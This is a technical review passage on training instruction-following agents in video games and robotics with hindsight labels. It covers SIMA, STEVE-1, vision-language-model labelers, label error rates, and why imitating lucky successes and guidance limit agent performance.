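The evaluation covered 1,485 tasks in seven environments. In the three research environments, a program could check the state of the world directly, such as whether the agent had lifted a green cube. Commercial games don't usually offer such access. No Man's Sky and Valheim often display text when a player collects something or completes a task, so software could evaluate some tasks in those games by reading the screen. People with at least 16 hours' experience of the game judged the remaining tasks from videos of the agent, typically with five judges per video.

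Judges failed an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then followed the instruction. In many research tasks, an agent failed immediately if it touched the wrong object. These scores therefore measure obedience better than STEVE-1's counts of dirt and wood, which an agent can raise while also doing things nobody requested.

Abi Raad and colleagues also tried a test that was easier to run, measuring how well the agent predicted human actions in recordings it hadn't trained on. Beyond the most basic skills, this measure correlated at most weakly with success in the game. This is a problem for behavioral cloning, because a low loss doesn't show that an agent follows instructions.

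SIMA did best in two of the simpler research environments and worse in commercial games. *One Agent, Many Environments*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports a 40% success rate in Goat Simulator 3. Fighting, building and using tools tended to be harder for SIMA than skills that need less precision.

For comparison, Abi Raad and colleagues trained several other agents. Google DeepMind charted their average performance relative to agents that had trained on a single environment:

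| Agent | Training data | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA | Many environments, including the one tested | About 165% |
| Single-environment agents | Only the environment tested | 100% |
| Agents in an unfamiliar environment | All the others | About 90% |
| Agent without language | Many environments, no instructions | Just over 30% |

The last row shows how well an agent does without language, when it can only do what players commonly do. It might gather resources, for example, when the task was to walk somewhere. SIMA did about five times as well, so it clearly used its instructions. But the agent without language lacked both the setters' live instructions and the players' later descriptions, so the experiment measures only their combined contribution. Separating the two would require another agent trained on only one of them.

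The other rows suggest that annotated play is useful beyond the game it came from. Agents new to an environment almost matched the specialists on average. They were good at going down hills and picking out objects by color, while the specialists were better at skills specific to the game.

On a separate set of No Man's Sky tasks, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time, the agent without language 11%, and experienced human players 60%. The judges didn't know when they were watching a person. Some players failed because they did unnecessary things first, such as opening the starship menu when told to recharge a mining beam. Strict scoring therefore partly explains the 60%, but SIMA still succeeded only a little over half as often as the human players.

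### SIMA 2 and its new base model

For the next version, *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a smaller model in Google's general-purpose Gemini family, to write keyboard and mouse commands as text. Most of the training data again came from people, through free play with later descriptions and setter-solver sessions. Bolton and colleagues also gave players set tasks, such as crafting a stone axe, which is another case where the instruction comes first. They also asked people which of two attempts carried out an instruction better, but used these preferences to evaluate agents and calibrate reward models.

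For supervised training, Bolton and colleagues cut most of the recordings into *spans*, each with one instruction and the matching frames and actions. Gemini models added further labels and reasoning. A much smaller set, the *bridge data*, trains the agent to connect its actions with what it says. For this set, the team picked high-quality examples of players completing an instruction, and Gemini Pro, a more capable model, wrote internal reasoning and dialogue to fit the frames and actions. The finished agent can work out that a house "colored like a ripe tomato" is the red one, tell the user where it is going, and walk there.

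After the supervised stage, the agent trained with reinforcement learning, using automatic success checks. It then completed 65% of the test tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). The 31% is not comparable with the 2024 results because the new tests were much harder, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025). Some time limits were as short as three seconds, which also hurt the human players' performance.

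SIMA 2 also handled unfamiliar games better. In Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, SIMA 2 managed 26 of 50 kinds of task, while the first SIMA managed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

It is unclear how much of the doubled success rate came from the annotated play. Gemini could barely act in these worlds before it was trained on gameplay. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on their prompts. Most of SIMA 2's ability to act therefore came from the later training, but that included reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Bolton and colleagues don't report separate game results for the supervised stage. They do so only for tests of coding, mathematics and science, where the model scored 4%, 25.5% and 16.3% below the original Gemini model. They call these losses minor, which seems an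 understatement for mathematics.

Gemini, the base model for SIMA 2, widened the range of instructions the agent understands. The first SIMA learned language from its game annotations and was limited to their vocabulary. SIMA 2 can follow instructions given in German or Mandarin, or as a picture of an ax next to a picture of a tree, although its gameplay data was in English. A good base model can thus make up for some of what annotators leave out, at least in wording.

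### What players did and what they meant

Bolton and colleagues point out a weakness in the players' later descriptions, which "are not causally tied to the player's intent". Suppose someone hunting a deer in Valheim crouches and creeps toward it from downwind, as the game requires, but the deer runs off. The player then picks some raspberries from a bush. Watching the recording later, they label the whole stretch "pick raspberries". The label is accurate, but an agent that imitates this example learns to crouch and creep before picking raspberries, whereas a solver who had been told to pick them would have walked to the bush.

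A player who remembers the hunt could instead label the first part "hunt a deer." That would explain the crouching, but it would pair the instruction with a failed attempt. Hindsight labels work because the behavior fulfills them, and sometimes the behavior doesn't fulfill a label that records the player's intent.

The missing causal link is not fatal in itself. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, set out the reason in a study of self-driving cars. Let $S$ be the situation, $A$ the driver's actions and $L'$ a label that someone writes afterward. Changing the label can't change what the driver already did:

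$$P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(L' = \ell'), S) = P(A \mid S),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(L' = \ell')$ means that someone sets the label to $\ell'$, whatever happened on the drive. But someone who merely reads the label learns something about the drive, so in general

$$P(A \mid L' = \ell', S) \neq P(A \mid S).$$

Behavioral cloning needs only the second relation. As Martinez-Sanchez and Greer note, a label that had no influence on the original driver can still influence a model trained on it, as STEVE-1's labels did.

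An annotator who chooses an instruction's words and timing after seeing how the recording ends can place "turn left" earlier than any driver would have heard it, or only after the turn has begun. Live instructions have natural timing. In Martinez-Sanchez and Greer's recordings, a passenger typically gave the first instruction about 23 seconds before the driver completed the maneuver. An agent trained on such data gets examples of what people do between hearing a request and fulfilling it, including how they look for the right place.

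Live instructions can also miss the speaker's intent. In one episode from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, a setter looked at a red toy airplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver went to the table, found a blue keyboard and lifted it. The request caused the action, but the setter had probably meant the airplane. An annotator who saw only the recording might have written "lift the keyboard", which describes the action more exactly than the original request. But the vague request is closer to what users say, and an agent has to handle such requests too.

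Putting the instruction first also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer trained four driving models on trips guided by a navigation app. The models' errors in predicting a driver's path fell by 23% to 59% on separate trips guided by a passenger, but their responses to the passenger's instructions remained inconsistent. A model can often predict the coming turn from the car's recent movement alone, much as it can predict a player's next actions from smooth human play.

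Reasoning written in hindsight raises another problem, which bears on SIMA 2's bridge data. *UI-TARS* (2025), a paper on an agent that operates computer interfaces, warns that an annotator who already knows the action may write a thought that merely justifies it. Its remedy was to have a model generate several thoughts and actions without seeing the recorded action, then keep a thought that led to the correct action. For *Game-TARS* (2025), researchers at ByteDance asked players to think aloud at least three times a minute as they played, because the researchers considered it nearly impossible to reconstruct those thoughts later. For SIMA 2, Bolton and colleagues required Gemini's reasoning to fit what was on the screen and what the player did. That rules out obvious contradictions, but a plausible explanation of the raspberry recording could still leave out the deer.

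Neither SIMA paper compares later descriptions with setter-solver data, so we don't know how much the mismatch between those descriptions and players' intent hurts the trained agent. A fair test would use the same recordings, starting model and amount of computation, and change only the instructions and their timing. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have collected data for such a test by asking four people to annotate their driving recordings afterward, but the results were still pending in November 2026. An equivalent test for games would have people describe setter-solver recordings without access to the setter's words, then train one agent on those descriptions and another on the original instructions.

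## Can a vision-language model write the labels?

People supplied most of SIMA's instructions, either live or by describing recordings afterward. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images or video along with text and answers in text, so it could write the descriptions instead. Google DeepMind used Gemini models to add labels to SIMA 2's recordings. Whether an agent can rely on such labels depends on how often they are wrong and, even more, on the kinds of errors they contain.

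### From a trained labeler to a borrowed one

The labeler that Cideron and colleagues built in 2019 had to learn from the agent's successes, and began relabeling failures once it had 1,000 successes to learn from. At that point it got only about one instruction in five right, but this was enough to make the agent succeed more often, and each success gave the labeler another correct example. However, the loop can't start until the agent sometimes succeeds, and it needs a program that recognizes success. The labeler also couldn't write instructions like "do not pick the red ball", because its examples showed only what the agent had picked up.

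A general-purpose VLM avoids the slow start because it has already learned the names of things from internet data. Sumers and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM, and an agent in a simulated house. They first trained the agent by behavioral cloning on recordings of people, leaving out every episode that mentioned any of ten objects, such as a plane, a car or a racket. The agent could therefore lift things but had not learned what the word "plane" meant. They then had it carry out the instruction "Lift an object" about 10,000 times. For each attempt, they gave Flamingo the last frame and the question "What is this object?" A program put "Lift a" in front of the answer, and they used these labels to train the agent in a second round of behavioral cloning.

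Before relabeling, the agent picked the requested object 7.1% of the time, no better than chance. Afterward, it succeeded 64.4% of the time. With perfect labels from the simulator it reached 97.9%, so the recordings contained enough information to learn the task, and the remaining gap comes from Flamingo's labeling mistakes.

The question put to the VLM determines what the agent learns. In a test with five objects in five colors, Sumers and colleagues labeled the same recordings twice, asking first for the object's name and then for its color. One agent learned to follow instructions such as "Lift a chair" (83.0% success) and another learned "Lift a red object" (80.6%). They also gave Flamingo examples of what an imaginary John Doe likes and had it label each lifted object as one he likes or one he hates. The retrained agent picked correctly 76.7% of the time when he liked food and disliked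 toys, and 64.2% when his tastes followed no pattern, where guessing would give 50%. So relabeling can teach a preference if somebody can state it and the VLM can recognize it in a picture.

### What a wrong label teaches

Sumers and colleagues then tried to improve the labels by showing 32 examples with the correct names to Flamingo. The share of labels that contained the right name rose from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the agent's performance fell from 64.4% to 52.9%.

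Flamingo's wrong labels explain this result. Without examples, they were often useless phrases such as "this is a raycasting object". With examples, Flamingo almost always gave one of the ten names, and when it couldn't identify the object the agent was holding, it often named something in the background.

Suppose the agent lifts a plane while a car stands behind it, and the VLM writes "Lift a car". The training example now contains frames that show both objects, the instruction "Lift a car", and the actions that lead to the plane. Behavioral cloning has no way to tell that this example is a mistake. For a given view $o$ and instruction $l$, the policy with the lowest loss reproduces the mixture in the data:

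$$\pi(a \mid o, l) = (1-\varepsilon)\, p_{\text{right}}(a \mid o, l) + \varepsilon\, p_{\text{wrong}}(a \mid o, l),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of examples with that view and instruction whose label is wrong, and the two $p$ terms are the action frequencies in the correctly and wrongly labeled examples. Say there are 100 such examples, and the agent went to the car in 70 of them and to the plane in 30. A policy trained on them will walk to the plane 30% of the time when a user asks for the car. Those 30 recordings are also missing from "Lift a plane", where they would have been useful. Had the VLM written "Lift a raycasting object" instead, the recordings would merely have gone to waste, because no user gives that instruction.

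Classifier-free guidance, which STEVE-1 uses, can hide some of this damage. If the agent goes to each object half the time without an instruction, guidance with $\lambda = 1$ raises its success with one from 70% to 84%. This works only if the right action is more common with the label than without it. If a VLM regularly mistakes planes for cars, guidance makes the agent more likely to fetch the plane when told to fetch a car.

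Precision therefore matters most. It is the share of recordings labeled with an instruction users will give that really show that instruction being carried out. In a regression across the ten objects and four sets of labels, Sumers and colleagues found that precision had nearly ten times as large an effect on the agent's success as overall accuracy did. In practice, this means it is worth discarding doubtful labels. When Flamingo had seen examples, its confidence was a good guide to its mistakes, and dropping the less confident half of those labels raised the agent's success from 52.9% to 78.6%, despite halving the data.

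This seems to conflict with how well Cideron and colleagues' agent coped with heavily corrupted labels, but those errors were random, so they didn't point consistently to one wrong object. Unlike an agent trained purely by imitation, theirs also kept receiving true rewards for its original instructions, which could correct what a bad label had taught it.

Wrong labels also do more harm when a scene allows more than one task. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) examines recordings of sensible robot behavior paired with the wrong instruction, such as "open the oven" for a robot that closes it. Finding these labels helped the trained policies most when a policy needed language to tell which task to do. If a scene offers only one sensible thing to do, a policy can do it whatever the label says. Games usually offer several, so wrong labels are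 likely to matter there.

### Labeling whole games

Lifting an object is a simple thing to describe, because one frame shows the result. Two recent projects label longer and more varied play.

*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model, to label trajectories in a version of Crafter. The game describes each step in a sentence that lists what the agent faces, what is nearby, what it carries and how healthy it is. The model receives this log with the question "What instruction is this trajectory following?" and proposes several answers. A buffer holds ten instructions at a time for the agent to practice, favoring those it completes only some of the time.

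The agent learns by reinforcement learning, not imitation, so it needs a reward for instructions that nobody has programmed the game to check. Zhang and colleagues compare embeddings:

$$r_t = \cos\big(f_{\text{state}}(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1}),\; f_{\text{instr}}(i)\big).$$

Here $f_{\text{state}}$ embeds what happened at step $t$, $f_{\text{instr}}$ embeds the instruction $i$, and the cosine is close to 1 when the two embeddings point the same way. An attempt counts as a success once the cosine passes a threshold. A low threshold sped up early learning but rewarded half-finished tasks, which held the agent back later.

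Without any reward from the game, the agent averaged 33.1% success on the game's 22 standard tasks. It placed a crafting table in 96% of attempts, defeated a zombie in 88% and made a wooden pickaxe in 77%. It had some success on about ten tasks, while the comparison agents each had some on fewer than four. One of those agents had trained on the game's true rewards, but it rarely received any because it rarely completed a task. The relabeled agent also handled reworded instructions such as "Your inventory requires wood; chop down several trees."

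Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes proposes misleading instructions, so they added instructions generated by fixed rules to compensate. They don't report how many of the model's proposals were wrong or how much the rules contributed. Few commercial games provide clear text descriptions of what is happening, so a labeler for most of them has to work from the screen.

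Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) do this on a large scale in *GameHorizon Suite*. They recorded 100 experienced players for 5,000 hours in 21 games, including Minecraft, Valorant and Cyberpunk 2077, and logged every key press and mouse movement. Their program cuts the recordings where the player starts doing something else, whereas STEVE-1's cuts at random moments. It translates keys into actions (Shift means sprint in Cyberpunk 2077), treats a stretch of walking and running as one event, and starts a new clip at a jump or an attack. When an input is ambiguous, such as a left click that could either attack or select an item, a VLM uses the frames to determine the action.

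The same kind of model then writes instructions at three time scales. For each clip of one to five seconds, it writes an instruction for the immediate operation. It merges neighboring clips that serve the same goal into stretches of one to two minutes and describes that goal. It then merges these into stretches of five to eight minutes and describes the player's strategy. This produces 6.18 million instructions, 5.95 million of them for the shortest clips. The instructions for longer stretches might help with a weakness of STEVE-1, which never trained on a goal more than ten seconds away.

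For the two shorter time scales, the VLM also sees the player's key presses, which it seems to need. Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, from the same model family that wrote the labels, to choose which of four action sequences a clip showed. It was right only 48% of the time when it saw just the frames.

Adding the short instruction to the frames raised the average score of four models on this test from 44.5% to 58.6%. However, the labeler had seen the keys when it wrote that instruction, so the improvement shows that the labels carry information about the actions but is weak evidence that they describe the player's purpose correctly. Wang and colleagues report no human check of the labels and trained no policy on them. *AceAction-5M* (2026), another dataset with layered instructions, includes checks by a model and by people.

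### How often are the labels wrong?

Two companion papers from the chipmaker NVIDIA provide labeling error rates for games and an agent trained on the labels. *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (Schmid and Frosio, 2026) describes an agent that drives in the racing game Trackmania, trained on about 21 minutes of human play. Every 0.3 seconds, the VLM Qwen3.5 answered three questions, each with a number from 0 to 100: is the car in the middle of the road, is it moving forward, and is it hitting the barriers?

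These numbers take the place of a written instruction. For each moment $t$, a program adds up the answers to question $j$ over the next 1.5 seconds, giving slightly less weight to later frames:

$$r_j(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{30} 0.99^k\, \hat{R}_j(t+k).$$

A high $r_1$ means that the driver then stayed in the middle of the road. The agent learns to predict the driver's key presses from recent frames, recent key presses and the three sums, so the sums serve as numerical hindsight labels. After training, a user can ask for a high or low value.

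The agent responded only weakly to requests. It spent 43% of the time in the middle of the road when asked to stay there and 37% when asked to keep away. An agent trained on the same recordings without labels spent 45% of the time there, more than the first agent did under either request, and touched the barriers less (5% of the time, against 9% and 11%). The request visibly affected the driving in the first curve, but the effect tended to vanish later on the track. Schmid and Frosio think small errors carry the car into situations the training data doesn't cover, where the agent stops responding properly.

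Faulty labels may also have contributed. In *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (Schmid and Frosio, 2026), a person answered the same three questions for 5,500 frames of Trackmania, and the researchers compared several VLMs with those answers. Qwen3.5 was right about barriers in 88% of frames. That sounds good, but the car touches a barrier in only about 11% of frames, so a model that always answered "no" would do slightly better. It is more telling to ask how many of the reported hits were real and how many of the real hits the model found:

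| Model | Reported hits that were real | Real hits found | Reported hits that were real, after correction | Real hits found, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 57% | 92% | 72% | 80% |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 75% | 43% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5 | 45% | 35% | 61% | 45% |
| Nemotron3-Omni | 11% | 0.2% | 57% | 82% |

Qwen3.5 missed about two thirds of the hits, and more than half of the hits it reported were false. ChatGPT-5.4 did best overall, but its terms of service forbid using its output to train other AI models.

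The correction in the table relies on the three answers being related. For example, a car scraping a barrier is unlikely to be in the middle of the road. For each question, Schmid and Frosio fitted a weighted sum of a VLM's three answers to the human ones. This turned Nemotron3-Omni's almost useless answers about barriers into fairly good ones, presumably because its numbers rose near a barrier but stayed too low to count as a "yes". The correction needs human answers for only a few minutes of play, which took less than an hour to collect. But the results come from one annotator and one short recording, and the researchers chose the best version of the correction using the frames held back for validation, so the results may somewhat overstate how well it works.

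Other remedies were less dependable. Telling ChatGPT-5.4 which keys the player was pressing raised the share of its reported hits that were real from 57% to 78%, but it found fewer of the real hits. The same information made Nemotron2-12B worse at judging whether the car was in the middle of the road. Larger images helped ChatGPT-5.4 a great deal with barriers; it found only 24% of hits when the frames were 128 pixels wide. Rewriting the prompts automatically gave mixed results.

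These results are for a game with clean graphics and a camera behind the car. Wreckfest, a demolition derby seen from the driver's seat, was much harder. Schmid and Frosio report F1 scores for it, which combine the two percentages in the table and reach 100 only if both are perfect. On barrier hits, ChatGPT-5.4 scored 15.7, and the correction raised this to only 21.9. They also note that content filters can block scenes of car accidents, which are much of what there is to label in a demolition derby.

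Studies outside games suggest that VLMs are better at identifying things than judging movement. In *IGRD* (2026), annotators checked labels for videos of people handling objects and found 96.7% of the instructions correct but only 82.4% of the movement directions. *CAST* (2025) reports that hindsight labels for a mobile robot were about 60% accurate. The VLM recognized landmarks well, but it would write "Move along the pathway toward the building" when the robot had left the path to reach the building. Training on these labels still improved the robot, so labels can be useful even at about 60% accuracy.

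### A purpose for every movement

Players do many things for no reason, but a VLM that has to describe a clip will usually give the action a purpose anyway. Someone waiting for a match to start may hop on the spot and swing the camera around, and a VLM could easily label this "scan the area for enemies". An agent that trains on this example learns to hop when told to look out for enemies. STEVE-1's labels can't have this error, because an embedding of the last 16 frames doesn't describe why the player acted. But GameHorizon's prompts require an instruction for every clip, and the VLM has no way to answer that the player wasn't doing anything in particular.

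Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem with robot arms and turned the labeler's task into a more constrained judgment. Their starting point is a standard reinforcement learning method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The robot makes several attempts at one instruction, and each attempt's reward $R_i$ becomes a score relative to the rest of the group:

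$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \delta},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's mean and standard deviation and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores are zero and the robot learns nothing.

When fewer than 80% of the attempts in a group succeed, Learning from Hindsight picks one of the failures and shows the video to a VLM, together with a list of the objects in the scene. The VLM must first decide whether the gripper touched anything. The prompt tells it to look for concrete signs, such as an object that tilts or a shadow that changes. If there was no contact, the VLM must answer "Nothing", and the method discards the label. Otherwise, the VLM writes one instruction of under 20 words.

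A separate query then checks every attempt in the group against the new instruction by comparing the first and last frames. The VLM answers yes, no or unsure, for a reward of 1, 0 or 0.5. An attempt that doesn't fit the instruction therefore gets little reward, even if the VLM wrote the instruction itself. Xu and colleagues found that removing any one of the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option reduced the method's advantage.

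On simulated tasks that differed from the robot's training demonstrations, Learning from Hindsight took 6 training steps to match the performance that plain GRPO plateaued at after about 30, using about a fifth as many attempts. On a physical robot told to put a green container in a bowl, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO, though each method was trained only once. The robot had tended to grab a roll of tape regardless of the instruction. GRPO treated these attempts only as failures, whereas with the new labels ("pick up the tape"), the robot learned which word belonged to which object.

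The labels had to match the behavior. With the correct labels, the robot succeeded at closing a microwave 94% of the time. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the labels among groups of attempts and changed nothing else, the success rate fell to 0%.

Some errors still get through. After a robot failed to put a wine bottle in a bowl, the VLM wrote that the robot had poured the bottle's contents into the bowl. Other methods add further checks. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels the failures of language-model agents, keeps a new goal only if the observations support it and two independent models agree that the agent achieved it. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) also verifies the instructions that a model writes for a robot's route. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to generate the instruction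 and the demonstration together, which avoids guesswork but can't label recordings of human players.

The success of Learning from Hindsight doesn't carry over directly to agents such as STEVE-1, because it trains by reinforcement learning and they train by imitation. Its robot kept practicing the original task with a true reward, and the method capped the influence of the relabeled attempts. Xu and colleagues also adapted a method that imitates the relabeled attempts. After 20 steps on one set of tasks, it reached 1.5% success, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight. This was a harsh test of imitation because the attempts came from a robot that mostly failed, and recordings of skilled players give a policy much better behavior to copy. But those recordings come without a reward that could expose a bad label, so an agent trained by imitation depends more on the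 labeler writing nothing rather than a bad label.

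## What stays wrong even when every label is true?

An agent trained on perfectly accurate labels would still have faults. A true label shows only that a stretch of play reached a goal, and the player may have played badly and been lucky. An agent that imitates the player makes the same choices but "cannot re-create the luck", as Russo (2026) writes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, a mathematical study of training on successful attempts.

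### Imitating lucky successes

In a hypothetical game, players often have to cross a ravine. Walking around to a bridge works 90% of the time, and a monster blocks the way the other 10%. Jumping is quicker but works only half the time, because the far edge sometimes crumbles, and nothing on the screen shows when it will. Players are impatient and jump 90% of the time, so they get across in $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 54\%$ of attempts.

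A perfect labeler writes "cross the ravine" for every successful crossing and "fall into the ravine" for every failed jump. Suppose 100 attempts include 45 successful jumps and 9 successful walks over the bridge. An agent that imitates these 54 examples will jump 83% of the time when a user tells it to cross. It will get across 57% of the time, compared with 90% if it always took the bridge. The failed jumps are evidence that jumping is the riskier choice, but their equally true labels put them under a different instruction.

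This problem depends on the crumbling being luck. If jumps failed because players pressed the key too late, the successful recordings would show well-timed jumps, and the agent could learn the timing. But for an agent that sees only the screen, anything hidden, such as a monster behind a wall, also counts as luck.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, use Bayes' rule to derive what imitation of relabeled play learns in general:

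$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\pi_{\text{play}}(a \mid s)\; p(g \mid s, a)}{p(g \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{play}}(a \mid s)$ is how often players choose action $a$ in situation $s$, $p(g \mid s, a)$ is how often they reach the goal $g$ after that choice, and $p(g \mid s)$ is how often they reach $g$ from $s$ across all actions. The trained policy picks each action in proportion to its popularity times its success rate, so relabeling does favor actions that work. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that if training learns these quantities exactly and the original play wasn't directed at particular goals, the agent does at least as well at any goal as the play it learned from.

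However, the agent only mildly prefers actions that work. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so no action can become more than $1/p(g \mid s)$ times as common as in the recordings. At the ravine, that limit is 1.85. If 1% of players took a perfectly safe third route, the agent would take it less than 2% of the time.

Russo works out the exact gain. For a single decision like this one, with $\rho$ as the success rate,

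$$\frac{\rho_{\text{agent}} - \rho_{\text{players}}}{\rho_{\text{players}}} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } p(g \mid s, a)}{\rho_{\text{players}}}\right)^2,$$

where the standard deviation is taken over the actions players choose. At the ravine it is 0.12, so the gain is $(0.12/0.54)^2$, or 4.9%, which takes 54% to 57%. The gain is small when nearly everyone makes the same choice or when the choice hardly matters. In Russo's own example, players choose equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement, although anyone with enough data could see which option is better.

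The same number also measures how far the policy has moved from the players' behavior. A developer can therefore estimate the gain without running the agent, by comparing its predictions with and without the label.

### Why guidance helps

Most of what STEVE-1 collected on request depended on classifier-free guidance, and Bayes' rule explains why it could help so much. The scores that guidance combines are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. Adding $\lambda$ times their difference is therefore the same as multiplying by a ratio of probabilities $\lambda$ times:

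$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(a \mid s, g) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s, g)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_{\text{play}}(a \mid s)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

By the earlier formula, the ratio in brackets equals $p(g \mid s, a)/p(g \mid s)$. The players' habits cancel, and only the success rate is left. Putting this back in gives

$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(a \mid s, g) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{play}}(a \mid s)\; p(g \mid s, a)^{1+\lambda}.$$

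Popularity still counts once, but success now counts $1+\lambda$ times. For $\lambda = 5$, the bridge gets a weight of $0.1 \times 0.9^6 = 0.053$ and the jump $0.9 \times 0.5^6 = 0.014$, so the agent takes the bridge 79% of the time:

| | Takes the bridge | Gets across |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 10% | 54% |
| Agent, $\lambda = 0$ | 17% | 57% |
| Agent, $\lambda = 1$ | 26% | 61% |
| Agent, $\lambda = 3$ | 54% | 72% |
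| Agent, $\lambda = 5$ | 79% | 82% |
| Agent, $\lambda = 10$ | 99% | 89% |

The agent could also get there by attempting the crossing many times, imitating its successes, and repeating the process. Each round multiplies by the success rate once more, so in this example $\lambda = 5$ has the same effect as six rounds but uses only the original recordings.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for agents that learn to reach goals by imitation. The paper also tests guidance on 24 simulated tasks, from steering through mazes to moving blocks, at a strength equivalent to $\lambda = 2$. Guidance raised success from 4% to 30% in the largest point maze, where the agent steers a simple dot, and from 13% to 37% on a single-cube task with camera images as input. It helped on most tasks and slightly hurt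 on a few, while success on several puzzle tasks stayed at or near zero with or without it.

The table's figures are correct only if the network has learned both distributions exactly, and guidance magnifies any error in those distributions. Suppose players turn around and walk away in one of every 1,000 attempts, and never get across when they do. The correct probability of walking away, given the instruction to cross, is then zero. If the network estimates it at 0.1% without the instruction and 0.3% with it, an agent with $\lambda = 5$ walks away in about 21% of attempts. Such errors may be why STEVE-1 got worse once $\lambda$ rose above 7, though Lifshitz and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

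In longer tasks, guidance is also limited because the success rate $p(g \mid s, a)$ measures how often players reached the goal after taking an action and then playing as usual. Guidance therefore finds the best next move for someone who will play like an average player afterward. A route that works only with unusually careful play gets a low success rate, even if the agent could play that carefully. Frans and colleagues describe guidance as one step of improvement, whereas full reinforcement learning would take many.

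### Two ways to end up worse

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies agents whose instruction is a target score. Each recording is labeled with the score it earned, so this is hindsight relabeling with a number as the label. In the paper's simplest example, an agent has three options. The first always gives 1 point. The second is a gamble that gives 1 point half the time but loses 2.5 points on average, and the third is also a gamble. The recordings contain all three equally often. Of the recordings that earned exactly 1 point, a third come from the second option, so an agent told to earn 1 point takes that gamble a third of the time and scores −0.17 on average.

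Paster and colleagues prove when a goal is safe to imitate, assuming unlimited data. An agent can reach a goal reliably if and only if knowing that the goal was reached reveals nothing more about how the game responded to the player's actions:

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, g).$$

"Cross the ravine" fails this test, because a jumper who got across must have landed on an edge that held. "Jump toward the far side" passes, because it depends only on the player. Labels that describe what the player did are safer than labels that describe the outcome. STEVE-1 uses the riskier kind, since its labels show what was on the screen at the end of a stretch of play. Paster and McIlraith, who had warned about goals based on final states, helped build STEVE-1 a year later.

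More data doesn't solve this. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the score-conditioned agent won about 60% of its games, and it did no better with all five million frames of training data than with 5% of them.

Paster and colleagues propose a fix, ESPER, that changes the labels. It trains a network to sort the recordings into groups, favoring groupings that help predict the player's actions and penalizing any that help another network predict what the game will do next. At the ravine, successful and failed jumps should end up in the same group, because they differ only by luck. Each recording's new label is its group's average score, which would be 50% for jumping and 90% for the bridge, and a user then asks for 90%.

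With ESPER, the agent won about 80% of its games of 2048 and always took the safe point in the gambling example. It also did better than the ordinary agent in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, although the paper reports the ordinary agent's best average result there as both 0.8 and 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the game behaves, and its training can be unstable. Paster and colleagues tested it only with scores as goals, so it is unknown whether it would work with image goals like those STEVE-1 uses.

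Eysenbach and colleagues found a different failure, which occurs when the recordings show someone who was already following instructions. Relabeling pools all the actions taken in a given situation, whatever the instruction was, and then favors those that led to the goal, and this pooling can make the agent lose skills it already had.

Two tasks from one of their examples show how this happens. Task A succeeds only with action 1, while task B succeeds 30% of the time with action 1 and 40% of the time with action 3. Suppose users request the two tasks equally often and the agent starts with the best action for each. Then 30% of the attempts at task A also fulfill task B, and relabeling turns them into examples of task B. After training on the relabeled data, the agent uses action 1 for 43% of its attempts at task B, and its success rate on that task falls from 40% to 36%. Another round lowers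 it to about 34%, and further rounds bring it close to 30%.

The problem could affect an agent that repeatedly relabels and imitates its own attempts, or a project that replaces the live instructions in setter-solver data with new ones. It doesn't arise for play that had no instructions.

Their repair trains an additional policy without goals, $\pi_N$, on the pooled recordings and uses it to cancel the pooling:

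$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s, g) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)\;\frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}.$$

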